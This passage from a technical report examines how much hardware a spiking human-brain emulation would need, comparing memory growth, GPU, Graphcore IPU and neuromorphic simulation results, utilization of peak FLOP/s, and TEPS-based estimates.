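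A similar simulation may be possible on JUPITER, a German supercomputer that *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) lists as the fifth fastest in the world, at $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Golosio and colleagues expect it to have room for 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. This is an extrapolation, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* said the team had "demonstrated" it. The largest network that Golosio and colleagues simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. For larger sizes, they had four GPUs each build their share of the network as if thousands of other GPUs existed, and measured the memory it took. The GPUs exchanged no spikes in those tests, so the results are good evidence that the network would fit in memory but little evidence of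 how fast it would run.

### The memory wall

Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than peak speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 trillion FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, while El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, has 1.74 quintillion FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes. Memory grew 540-fold, or about 1.9-fold every two years, while peak speed grew 42,400-fold.

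Small differences in these rates make a large difference to a forecast. The last two columns are calculated from the growth rates.

| Resource | Growth every two years | Years to grow 10-fold | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Memory capacity | 1.9 | 7 | 22 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 10 | 29 |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 | 14 | 41 |

Eight Rubins have enough 32-bit peak throughput for a brain emulation that needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, but not enough memory. They have only 2.3 terabytes, and $10^{14}$ synapses at 7 bytes each need 300 times that. If the memory that a fixed budget buys grows 1.9-fold every two years, a budget that buys eight Rubins today will buy enough memory in about 18 years. A forecast based on peak FLOP/s would therefore be about 18 years too early, or more if the links between chips turn out to be the limit.

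The size of the error depends on which peak the forecaster extrapolates. From the V100 of 2017 to the Rubin, peak throughput on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs rose about 40-fold for 16-bit matrix products but only about 9-fold for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth rose about 21-fold, from 0.9 to 19.2 trillion bytes per second. Bandwidth has therefore grown faster than peak throughput for the kind of arithmetic that spiking simulators use, and has fallen behind mainly the matrix units. A forecaster who extrapolates the matrix peak will be much further off than one who uses the 32-bit peak.

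### Generating synapses instead of storing them

Some simulators avoid most of the memory problem by not storing the synapses. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that always produces the same sequence if it starts from the same number, called a seed. In 2021 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny described how GPU simulators can use this, a method they call procedural connectivity. When neuron 500 fires, the program computes a seed from the number 500 and uses it to generate the neuron's targets, weights and delays. It adds the weights to the targets' inputs and then discards the synapses. The next time neuron 500 fires, the same seed produces the same synapses.

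The program has to store only the seed and the rules for drawing connections, such as the probability that a neuron in one population connects to a neuron in another. This is how the macaque model described earlier ran on a single Titan RTX, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing the model's 24.2 billion synapses at 7 bytes each would take 169 gigabytes.

Feng and colleagues developed a version for LineShine. In the same small test, it reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original, compared with 65% for the shorter tables alone. They say it has little effect on running time. It also makes use of the processor's matrix units, because multiplying small integer matrices is a fast way to generate random numbers.

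However, procedural connectivity works only if the synapses are random draws from a rule, as they are in both human-scale models. Lu and colleagues used MRI scans of one co-author to set how many neurons each voxel has and how strongly the voxels connect, but the individual synapses within those limits are random. The model therefore resembles that person's brain only at the scale of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

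To emulate a particular brain synapse by synapse, a program would have to store that brain's measured wiring, because no seed would reproduce it. A 64-bit seed can produce only about $10^{19}$ different networks, while the number of ways to wire $10^{14}$ synapses has hundreds of trillions of digits. The program could compress the wiring, though. Listing a neuron's 1,160 or so targets would take at least 28 bits (3.5 bytes) per target if they were spread at random over the whole brain, but 11 bits would be enough if they all lay among the nearest million neurons. Each weight might add only a few bits, so compression could plausibly shrink the 7 bytes per synapse to 2 or 3. The $10^{14}$ synapses would still fill about 700 to 1,000 Rubins.

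Learning is a further obstacle, because a seed always produces the original weights. If synapses change with experience, the program has to store their current strengths even if it can regenerate the wiring. At 4 bytes per weight, regenerating the wiring saves only 3 of the 7 bytes. Feng and colleagues use fixed synapses because, they say, too little is known about how plasticity works across the whole brain. If synapses can also form and disappear, the program has to record the wiring changes as well. For simulations on many GPUs, Golosio and colleagues leave that to future work, along with efficient ways to load a measured wiring diagram from a file.

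## How much does better-suited hardware recover?

Chips that keep memory beside their processors have run the full cortical microcircuit up to 22.7 times faster than real time, about six times as fast as the best published GPU result. They also tend to use less energy per synaptic event. The fastest of these machines owed its speed to finding and moving data quickly. It used only about 0.06% of its peak FLOP/s, so its arithmetic units were as idle as a GPU's.

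### The microcircuit on Graphcore chips

In October 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues set the current speed record on four Bow IPUs, machine-learning accelerators from the British company Graphcore. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of local memory. A core can access any address in that memory in six clock cycles, however scattered the addresses are. It runs six threads in strict rotation, one instruction at a time, so the data a thread requests arrives by its next turn. The four chips hold the whole network, and the program never reads from external memory.

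Routing the spikes is harder. If the 3,880 synapses of one neuron were scattered across all 5,888 cores, most cores would hold one or none, and every core would have to check every spike against its own synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues instead treat the cores as a grid with 16 rows and 368 columns. Each row corresponds to a source group of about 4,800 neurons, and each column to a target group of about 210. Each core stores only the synapses from its row's neurons to its column's neurons.

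When a neuron fires, its number goes to the 368 cores in its row, one per column, and each of them processes about ten synapses. About 25 neurons fire per step in the whole network, so with 16 rows each core looks up 1.5 spikes per step on average. The 16 cores in each column then add up the input they have collected for the neurons they share. More rows would mean fewer spikes for each core to look up but more partial sums to store and add, while fewer rows would mean larger lookup tables. The data would not fit on four chips with 4 rows, or with 64 or more.

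Graphcore's *Product description* gives the machine that houses four Bow IPUs a peak of 349 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. At 22.7 times real time, the event-driven count of $8.7 \times 10^9$ FLOPs per biological second comes to

$$U = \frac{8.7 \times 10^9 \times 22.7}{3.49 \times 10^{14}} \approx 0.057\%$$

of that peak. Allowing 5 to 20 FLOPs per neuron update gives 0.03 to 0.1%. If the additions that merge the partial sums also count as useful, the figure rises to roughly 0.13%.

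One time step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,150 clock cycles. In that time, an average core updates 13 neurons and handles 16 synaptic events, which takes about 150 of the 260,000 FLOPs it could have done.

The memory is mostly idle too. The machine's on-chip memory can supply 261 trillion bytes per second, and reading the synapses takes 0.06% of that. Traffic for the ring buffers and partial sums brings the total to only around 1%. The IPUs' speed at this job therefore comes from reaching scattered addresses quickly and getting spikes from one core to another within a few microseconds, rather than from high bandwidth. On a GPU, the kernel launches alone may take 10 microseconds per step.

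The pair of EPYC nodes on which Kurth and colleagues ran the same model is a fair conventional comparison for the IPUs. Both systems had four processors made with the same 7-nanometre process, and the IPUs were 12 times as fast. Judged by peak FLOP/s, though, the IPUs look no better than ordinary chips. If speed were proportional to peak FLOP/s, running the microcircuit in exactly real time would take 15 trillion FLOP/s on the IPUs, 22 trillion on the RTX 4090 and 2.7 trillion on a single EPYC node. But the EPYC's speed doesn't scale this way, since a second node made the simulation only about a quarter faster.

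The IPUs are faster but have the same problem. Eight IPUs ran the microcircuit at most 15.6 times faster than real time, which was slower than with four IPUs. Each core had half as many neurons to update, but updating neurons was already the quickest phase, and the spikes had to travel further. Utilization fell to about 0.02%.

### What the energy figure includes

Schöfmann and colleagues report 13 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per synaptic event, less than a fifth of the 74 for the RTX 4090. However, the GPU figure is for a whole workstation at the wall socket, while the IPU figure covers only the four chips, which drew about 290 watts together. Graphcore caps the machine's total power at 1,700 watts. If it had drawn that much throughout the run, the figure would have been 78 nanojoules, even without counting the host computer. The energy saving over the GPU could therefore be anything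 from nothing to a factor of five or six. A factor of two or three seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has published a wall-socket measurement for the IPU machine.

### Too little room for a bigger network

An IPU has 0.9 gigabytes of on-chip memory, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of external memory. Schöfmann and colleagues say that the next standard models after the microcircuit, which have at least ten times as many neurons, are hard to fit. The four-chip machine can also hold up to 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but storing the synapses there would bring back the slow reads that the design avoids.

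At 7 bytes each, a whole brain's $10^{14}$ synapses would fill about 780,000 IPUs, compared with 2,400 Rubins. The IPUs would have a combined 32-bit peak of $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, which is 68,000 times Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain. For the Rubins, the factor is about 300. Although the IPU suits spikes better, it is much worse on peak FLOP/s per emulated brain because it has far more arithmetic units per byte of memory.

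For networks that do fit, simulating a day of biological time takes about an hour, so a neuroscientist could watch a microcircuit learn over simulated weeks. Building the routing tables takes about two minutes, and recompiling after a change to the neuron model takes only seconds. However, the IPU's software requires data structures of fixed size, so a model that grows new synapses would need memory reserved for them in advance.

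### Machines built for spikes

Like Graphcore's IPU, neuromorphic hardware in the sense used here places memory beside many small processors, but its processors communicate by spikes. Its makers designed it with brain-like networks in mind, whereas Graphcore didn't design the IPU for neuroscience.

SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is the largest digital example. Each chip has up to 18 simple ARM cores running at 200 MHz, each with 64 kilobytes of data memory, and a router that copies spikes to every destination chip. The largest SpiNNaker machine has more than a million cores. The cores use 32-bit fixed-point numbers and have no floating-point hardware, so the machine's peak FLOP/s is, strictly speaking, zero.

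SpiNNaker's designers intended it to run in real time with 1-millisecond steps. The microcircuit needs 0.1-millisecond steps, and in 2018 the machine had to run it 20 times slower than real time. A year later it reached real time on the same kind of chip, after programmers made it process incoming spikes in parallel and chose initial voltages that avoided a burst of firing in the first step. The improved version used 576 chips. If each core can do one arithmetic operation per cycle, the useful work came to about 0.4% of capacity, close to the figure for a single EPYC node. Small, slow cores leave less arithmetic capacity unused, but they still leave most of it unused.

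The fastest machines before the IPU used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. Senk and colleagues describe two. CsNN runs the microcircuit four times faster than real time on 345 nodes of an IBM system, generating synapses from seeds as needed instead of storing them. neuroAIx reaches 20 times real time with 35 FPGA boards. It has dedicated circuits for integrate-and-fire neurons, and extra links between distant boards so that spikes make fewer stops.

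neuroAIx keeps its synapses in external memory, yet it is nearly as fast as the IPUs. Its circuits read that memory directly and begin fetching synapse data before they need it. At 7 bytes per synapse, each board would have to read less than 4 gigabytes per second, which is a modest rate. So on-chip storage isn't the only way to reach this speed. A machine that hides the delay of each read well enough can use cheaper and much larger memory.

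BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, gives each neuron its own analog circuit. The circuit's voltage obeys equations like those of the membrane, so the machine solves them without arithmetic. It runs 10,000 times faster than biology. However, a wafer-sized module has only 43 million synapses, while the microcircuit has 300 million, and so far only a reduced version of the model fits. The researchers also had to replace the model's current-based synapses with the conductance-based ones that the circuits provide. Each chip of the newer BrainScaleS-2 has 131,072 synapses, so the full model would need more than 2,000 chips.

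| System | Hardware | Speed (real time = 1) | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 576 chips | 1 | 601 | Slow cores from an old chip process |
| CsNN, 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 4 | 284 | Synapses must follow a random rule |
| neuroAIx, 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 20 | 48 | A new neuron model may need new circuits |
| BrainScaleS, 2025 | 1 wafer | 10,000 | Under 12 | Reduced network only |
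| Bow IPU, 2026 | 4 chips | 22.7 | 13 | On-chip memory |

The energy figures cover different equipment. SpiNNaker's includes power supplies and fans, while neuroAIx's covers the FPGA boards. Schöfmann and colleagues also list a single newer FPGA that runs the microcircuit about 1.3 times faster than real time. It uses an estimated 9 nanojoules per event, counting only its programmable circuits.

### Comparing chips of the same generation

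SpiNNaker's age makes its results look poor beside a modern GPU's. Its chips are made on a 130-nanometre process, while the RTX 4090's are made on a 5-nanometre one. Senk and colleagues therefore compare each machine with what conventional hardware of its own generation would probably achieve.

On CPUs and GPUs, the real-time factor has fallen roughly with the square of the process node. SpiNNaker and the FPGA systems are much faster than this trend predicts for a CPU or GPU with transistors of the same size. By the same square rule, at 5 nanometres SpiNNaker would run about 680 times faster than real time and neuroAIx about 630 times, compared with 3.7 times for the RTX 4090. The two projections agree closely although the machines' designs have little in common. Senk and colleagues think that the goal of 100 times real time is plausible for such dedicated hardware, and by the square rule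 both machines would reach it at about 13 nanometres.

This is decent evidence that specialization helps, but a factor of 170 over the GPU is probably far too optimistic. The comparison ignores the number of chips, and SpiNNaker used 576 while the GPU result used one. Shrinking transistors also doesn't shorten the links between boards. At 630 times real time, a step would last 0.16 microseconds, less than the 0.5 microseconds that one message takes on a modern InfiniBand network. As a rough check, the rule would put a dedicated 7-nanometre machine at about 320 times real time, while the IPU reached 22.7. A chip designed for spikes might beat the IPU, but nobody has shown that it would be 14 times faster.

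A smaller experiment shows more clearly how little peak arithmetic can matter. Aizaz and colleagues ran their spoken-digit network on FeNN, the fixed-point processor they built on an FPGA, and on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, a module of similar size and power. FeNN can do 32 operations per cycle at 166 MHz, or 5.3 billion per second. The Jetson's 32-bit peak is around 1.3 trillion FLOP/s, about 240 times as much. FeNN was still twice as fast, and it used 8 nanojoules per synaptic event against the Jetson's 18, excluding idle power. The main layer had only 256 neurons, too few to occupy a GPU, so FeNN's advantage would probably shrink on a larger network.

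### Synaptic operations per second

Neuromorphic chip makers often quote synaptic operations per second instead of FLOP/s. A synaptic operation is usually one synaptic event, so it includes finding the synapse and moving its data. A FLOP corresponds only to the addition, which neuromorphic chips often do in low-precision integers.

IBM reported a peak of 58 billion synaptic operations per second for its 2014 TrueNorth chip. If each operation counted as one FLOP, TrueNorth would look 1,400 times slower than an RTX 4090 at its 32-bit peak. But the 4090 delivered only about 3.5 billion synaptic events per second when it ran the microcircuit, a sixteenth of TrueNorth's figure. This second comparison favors TrueNorth, because it sets TrueNorth's peak against the 4090's measured speed. TrueNorth also couldn't run the microcircuit, because each of its neurons can have at most 256 inputs.

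The unit also leaves out neuron updates, which account for most of the microcircuit's arithmetic, and the number of synaptic operations depends on the counting convention. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (2025) distinguishes three counts. Dense operations include every possible connection and every silent neuron. Effective accumulates include only the additions that spikes trigger through existing synapses. Effective multiply-accumulates are the equivalent for networks whose neurons send graded values, which require multiplication as well as addition. For the microcircuit, the dense count is about 62,000 times the effective accumulate count.

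Intel rated Hala Point, a 2024 machine with 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, at 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations per second, but also at 20 quadrillion operations per second on a conventional deep network. Nine-tenths of that network's weights had been removed, and only about a tenth of its neurons were active at a time, so the larger figure appears to include a great many operations that the chips skipped.

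Synaptic operations per second can mislead about brain emulation in the same way as FLOP/s. Carlsmith's inputs imply $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ synaptic events per second for a human brain, and Hala Point's 380 trillion falls within that range. But Hala Point can store only 128 billion synapses, so storing $10^{14}$ would take about 780 machines. At Intel's maximum of 2,600 watts each, they would draw about 2 megawatts, which is reasonable for a supercomputer. However, Hala Point averages only 111 synapses per neuron when full, and Schöfmann and colleagues note that Loihi and TrueNorth restrict weight precision, delays and neuron behavior.

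### Bottlenecks that operation counts miss

Counting synaptic operations doesn't reliably predict speed on neuromorphic chips either. Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, tested three of them: Loihi 2, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck. On Loihi 2 and the AKD1000, as on the IPUs, the busiest core sets the pace. For Loihi 2, the time per step has a lower limit of roughly

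$$t_{\text{step}} \ge \max\left(a\,S_{\text{max}},\ b\,N_{\text{max}}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{max}}$ is the largest number of synaptic operations on any core, $N_{\text{max}}$ the largest number of neuron updates, and $a$ and $b$ the time that each takes.

Yik and colleagues measured the effect of an uneven load by silencing the same overall share of neurons in different patterns. When all layers were equally active, the time per step fell in proportion to activity. When some layers were much more active than others, it no longer did. But on Loihi 2, the results fell on a single line when time per step was plotted against the busiest core's synaptic operations. The line went flat where neuron updates limited the speed instead. They call this graph the floorline, after the roofline.

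Messages between cores can slow a chip further. Spreading a layer over more cores gives each core less to do, but every spike then has to reach more cores. Widening the network adds even more traffic. If every layer becomes twice as wide, each has four times as many weights and fills four times as many cores, and message traffic grows eightfold. In one test, placing a layer's cores apart from one another, so that their messages took different routes, made the chip faster.

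Fewer operations sometimes brought no speedup. Removing up to 90% of the weights from image-processing networks didn't make them run faster on Loihi 2 or the AKD1000. By default, Loihi 2 stored all the weights, including the zeros, in full tables. A compressed format was slower until about 70% of the weights were removed, because decoding it took longer than reading the zeros.

These were mostly machine-learning networks, and only Speck ran a spiking one, so the measured thresholds don't carry over to brain simulation, though the three kinds of bottleneck probably do. For example, dividing the microcircuit further, across eight IPUs, made communication the larger problem.

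Theory also gives little reason to expect a general gain in speed. *A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms* (Aimone, 2025) compares an ideal neuromorphic machine with a conventional one that has unlimited processors, and finds no general advantage in running time or size. The neuromorphic machine can have an advantage in energy, because it uses energy only where activity changes something, while a conventional machine uses it on every operation its program schedules. This advantage can grow with the size of the problem if activity is sparse and dies down over time. Spiking in the cortex is sparse but doesn't die down, so a brain emulation meets only one of the two conditions.

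### The chip "478 times faster" than a GPU

*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, July 2026) reported on a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that models brain structures in real time. Peking University made a stronger claim in its headline, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that specialized hardware had closed most of the gap for brain emulation.

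According to the abstract of the underlying paper, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the researchers used the chip to reconstruct the brain's folded surface as a three-dimensional mesh, which could help a surgeon navigate. The chip doesn't simulate neurons. The method puts a neural network inside an equation for how a surface deforms and solves the equation in small steps whose length depends on the error.

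The chip was 50 to 478 times faster than NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020. The researchers got those figures by combining hardware measurements with simulations, and didn't time the complete system on a finished machine. Compared with other specialized hardware for the same kind of calculation, the chip was 4 to 36 times faster and used 12 to 25 times less power.

It is a good result for in-memory computing, which performs arithmetic inside the memory. Usually, each cell of a grid stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Voltages applied to the rows produce currents that add up along the columns, which gives a matrix product without moving any weights. But a plain grid has a cell for every possible connection, so it suits dense networks best. For the microcircuit, it would need 6 billion cells, about 95% of them empty.

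### Would a purpose-built chip pay?

It would be easy to design a chip with much higher utilization. An IPU core can do 32 FLOPs per cycle. If it could do only one, the arithmetic in each step of the microcircuit, including the partial sums, would still take only 4% of the available time. The simulation would run at nearly the same speed, and utilization would rise from 0.06% to almost 2%. This would save some silicon and power, but the synapses would take up as much memory as before. Leaving unneeded arithmetic units out of a dedicated chip is fairly cheap, but fitting more memory near the processors is expensive, and AI companies are already spending heavily on that.

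Developing a chip also has a high fixed cost. Graphcore had raised more than \$730 million and had over 650 staff, according to slides for a training course (Bohl, 2022). The money paid for several products and a large body of software, so it overstates the cost of one chip, but no neuroscience laboratory could afford even a tenth of it. Schöfmann and colleagues could use Graphcore's IPUs only because investors had expected a market in AI. Senk and colleagues argue that building a neuromorphic system is justified if it beats mass-produced chips running the best available software in at least one respect. That standard keeps rising because other customers pay for each new generation of GPUs.

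A large, well-funded project to emulate a human brain could sensibly order its own hardware, preferably with far more memory per chip. At the IPU's capacity, $10^{14}$ synapses would need 780,000 chips. Spread over that many chips, the \$730 million design cost comes to about \$940 each, which is small next to the \$10,000 Carlsmith listed for a V100.

Inflexibility would be a bigger problem for such a project. Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. A chip with fixed circuits for integrate-and-fire neurons would be useless if the emulation turned out to need ion channels in every branch, or a form of learning that the chip's designers had left out. SpiNNaker remained usable after a wrong guess about the time step because its cores run ordinary programs. Researchers had to change the microcircuit model to fit it on BrainScaleS. Aizaz and colleagues report that neuromorphic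 systems are not available off the shelf and are hard to connect to other software, and that FPGA designs with fixed functions have to go back through the design tools whenever the model changes. Programmable processors like FeNN avoid that step but are slower.

General-purpose chips could also become better at irregular work. Scheffler (2026), in *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, notes that such programs typically use less than 10% of the arithmetic units on today's CPUs and GPUs. Scheffler proposes placing a small unit beside each core to work through a list of addresses and fetch the data, leaving the core free for arithmetic. Scheffler tested the idea on spiking networks, sparse matrices and physical simulations, and helped build a 432-core chip system that uses it. The additions have a much wider market than brain simulation,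 and the chip remains competitive on dense work. If a large manufacturer adopted something similar, neuroscientists would get much of the benefit of a dedicated design without paying for one.

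## How large is the gap once hardware is taken into account?

The 2008 roadmap's figure for a spiking brain is $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's median for matching what the brain does is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which suggests that emulation takes a thousand times as much computing power. Converting both figures to the peak FLOP/s of machines that could do the work gives a ratio of 1,200 to 14,000. The simple ratio of 1,000 is near the low end of that range only because two large errors nearly cancel. The roadmap's figure is about a hundred times too high as a count of useful operations, but the simple ratio also ignores that spiking simulations use a share of peak FLOP/s at least a hundred times smaller than a well-run dense network does.

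### Replacing each figure

The cortical microcircuit needs about $8.7 \times 10^9$ useful FLOPs per biological second for its 77,169 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1.1 million times as many. At the same rate per neuron, it would need $9.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, only ten times the anchor.

The peak FLOP/s of the machine is this count divided by the utilization. For one microcircuit, the utilization $U$ is the useful count $F$ divided by the real-time factor $q$ and the hardware's peak $P$, so the count cancels:

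$$\frac{F}{U} = q \times P$$

Counting 20 FLOPs per neuron update instead of 10 nearly doubles both the useful work and the utilization, so the hardware estimate stays the same. That estimate therefore depends on measured running times, not on how we count operations.

In the published runs on standard chips, the peak hardware throughput needed to simulate one microcircuit in exactly real time ranged from 2.7 trillion FLOP/s, on a computer with two EPYC processors, to 32 trillion, on an RTX 4090 running NEST GPU. The Graphcore chips needed 15 trillion. The table, calculated for this report, multiplies the lowest and highest figures by 1.1 million and compares the results with a dense system at 40% utilization, which is about what well-tuned training runs achieve.

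| Basis of comparison | Emulation (FLOP/s) | Anchor (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts | $10^{18}$ | $10^{15}$ | 1,000 |
| Useful operations | $9.7 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{15}$ | 10 |
| Peak needed, best case (EPYC) | $3.1 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 1,200 |
| Peak needed, worst case (RTX 4090) | $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 14,000 |

The gap is even wider when measured in chips, because the dense system can use a GPU's peak rate for 16-bit matrix products, while the emulation is limited to the peak rate for ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The dense system would need about 0.6 of a Rubin GPU, while the emulation would need 98,000 to 276,000 at the utilizations measured on the Titan RTX and the RTX 4090.

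Those chip counts are probably too high, because each Rubin would simulate several microcircuits' worth of neurons at once and so spend less of its time on fixed delays. But at 7 bytes per synapse, a brain wired as densely as the microcircuit would still need at least about 8,100 Rubins to hold its synapses in memory, 13,000 times as many as the dense system needs.

Two standard supercomputer tests help check the size of the correction. Linpack solves a dense system of equations, while the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves one whose matrix is almost all zeros. Both use 64-bit numbers. The HPCG scores below are from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The Linpack scores are from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), except Frontier's and Aurora's, which are from Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500 as Chinese HPC*.

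| Supercomputer | Linpack (quadrillion FLOP/s) | HPCG (quadrillion FLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |

LineShine kept its lead on both tests in November with the same scores, according to *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026). Its HPCG score is close to the 24.44 quadrillion FLOP/s that Feng and colleagues' whole-brain simulation sustained on the same machine.

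The same hardware therefore does dense arithmetic roughly 30 to 180 times as fast as sparse arithmetic. The table of corrected ratios assumes a factor of about 125 in the best case and 1,500 in the worst. The HPCG results support the best case and suggest that the worst case includes something besides sparsity, most likely the fixed delays of running a small network on a large chip.

### What scaling up the microcircuit leaves out

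Multiplying one microcircuit by 1.1 million treats the brain as separate patches of cortex that never exchange spikes. The simulation of macaque visual cortex on 32 linked V100s had a utilization of about 0.007%. At that utilization, simulating a human brain would need $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ peak FLOP/s, or 55,000 times as much as the dense system.

The microcircuit's small size has the opposite effect, because the fixed delays in each time step would hardly grow if a chip had more neurons to simulate. The LineShine simulation reached about 1.1% of peak, even though its processes had to exchange spikes across the whole machine. If its operations are comparable with the microcircuit's, a brain would need $9 \times 10^{17}$ peak FLOP/s, and the ratio would fall to about 350. Whether they are comparable is very uncertain, because Feng and colleagues don't give a real-time factor, so nobody outside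 the project can check how many operations the simulation needed per biological second.

Scaling by neuron number assumes that every neuron has 3,880 synapses, but about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells with a few inputs each. Leaving out all cerebellar synapses would lower the useful FLOP count by only 9%, because most of the arithmetic goes to updating neurons. But delivering spikes takes much of the running time, so the hardware could shrink by up to a factor of five, as could the memory.

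Scaling by number of synapses avoids this problem, but estimates of the brain's synapse count differ by a factor of ten. A brain with $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses is equivalent to 0.33 to 3.3 million microcircuits. The ratio of peak FLOP/s then ranges from about 370 to 43,000. The overhead of linking thousands of chips seems the most important and least certain of the omitted factors, since it could cancel most of the gain from a larger network.

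### Does the anchor deserve dense utilization?

Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s comes largely from counting spikes through synapses and the operations that decide when neurons fire. This work is sparse, much like the microcircuit's, so a machine doing it would presumably use its hardware about as inefficiently and need $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $4 \times 10^{18}$ peak FLOP/s. The same correction would then apply to both the emulation and the anchor, and the emulation would need only ten times as much hardware as the anchor.

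The anchor reaches 40% utilization only if a dense network can do the same job with the same number of operations, and only with a large batch. A system that does what one brain does in real time produces each output from the one before, like a language model writing for a single user. The table uses the utilizations measured for Qwen3-32B with one user and with 32 users.

| How the machine does $10^{15}$ FLOP/s of useful work | Utilization | Peak needed (FLOP/s) | Emulation needs this many times more |
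|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, large batches | 40% | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 1,200 to 14,000 |
| Dense network, 32 copies | 7.8% | $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ | 240 to 2,800 |
| Dense network, one copy | 0.33% | $3.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 10 to 120 |
| Sparse program, spike by spike | 0.03 to 0.3% | $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $4 \times 10^{18}$ | 10 |

For a single artificial mind compared with a single emulated one, the gap is a factor of 10 to 120. It grows into the thousands with many copies, because copies of a dense network can share each read of the weights and copies of an emulation mostly can't. Forecasts of when the first emulation could run should therefore use a very different ratio from estimates of what a million digital workers would cost.

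Drexler's comparisons of AI systems with parts of the brain suggest that $10^{15}$ dense operations per second are enough, and so does the computation used by current language models. Reflection's Beam uses 23.4 billion weights per token, so writing 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone types, takes about $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s. That is 200 times less than $10^{15}$, though Beam doesn't have to control a body or learn from each day's experience.

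The deep networks that reproduce the signals of real neurons point the other way. If every neuron needed a dense stand-in like the one that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the brain would take $2 \times 10^{21}$ dense FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, that is 140 to 1,600 times the peak needed for the scaled-up microcircuit, so the dense system would be the more expensive of the two. (The comparison is somewhat unfair, since those stand-ins copy a far more detailed neuron than the microcircuit's.)

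Matching a brain's abilities doesn't require copying its neurons, so the evidence from working AI systems seems more relevant to a functional anchor. That evidence makes dense utilization a reasonable assumption for most cognitive work, but it doesn't show that the right number is $10^{15}$.

### Traversed edges per second

One way around the problem is to use a unit that suits sparse work, such as traversed edges per second (TEPS). In computer science, a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), and TEPS measures how fast a computer can follow those edges. Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers, uses this unit.

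*Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025) describes the benchmark, which uses a random graph with 16 edges for every vertex. The program picks a starting vertex and works outward until it has found every vertex it can reach. The score is the number of edges in that connected part of the graph divided by the time taken, averaged over 64 starting points using a harmonic mean, which gives slow runs more weight. The search involves almost no arithmetic, so the score depends mainly on how quickly the machine can look up scattered addresses and pass messages.

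AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counts an edge as traversed whenever a spike crosses a synapse:

$$\text{TEPS} = (1.8 \text{ to } 3.2) \times 10^{14} \ \text{synapses} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 2) \ \text{spikes per second}$$

This gives 0.18 to $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS, which is a rate of synaptic events. AI Impacts argues that communication is a plausible bottleneck for the brain, because it limits other large computers and because the brain spends a lot of matter and energy on axons, the fibers that transmit spikes. It puts the energy share at 10% or more. The brain's communication is also easier to estimate than its computation, since spikes carry most long-distance signals and researchers can count them. Carlsmith lists the approach as a fourth method of estimating the brain's computing power, but says he hasn't vetted the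 results.

AI Impacts then converts TEPS to FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. Applying that ratio to the brain gives $0.9 \times 10^{16}$ to $34 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar.

Newer machines show that the ratio varies even among computers. The TEPS scores in the table come from the June 2025 Graph500 list, and the ratios use the Linpack scores given earlier.

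| Source of the ratio | Billion TEPS | Billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s | The brain's FLOP/s at this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' eight machines (median) | – | 1.9 | $9 \times 10^{15}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Fugaku | 204,068 | 0.46 | $4 \times 10^{16}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
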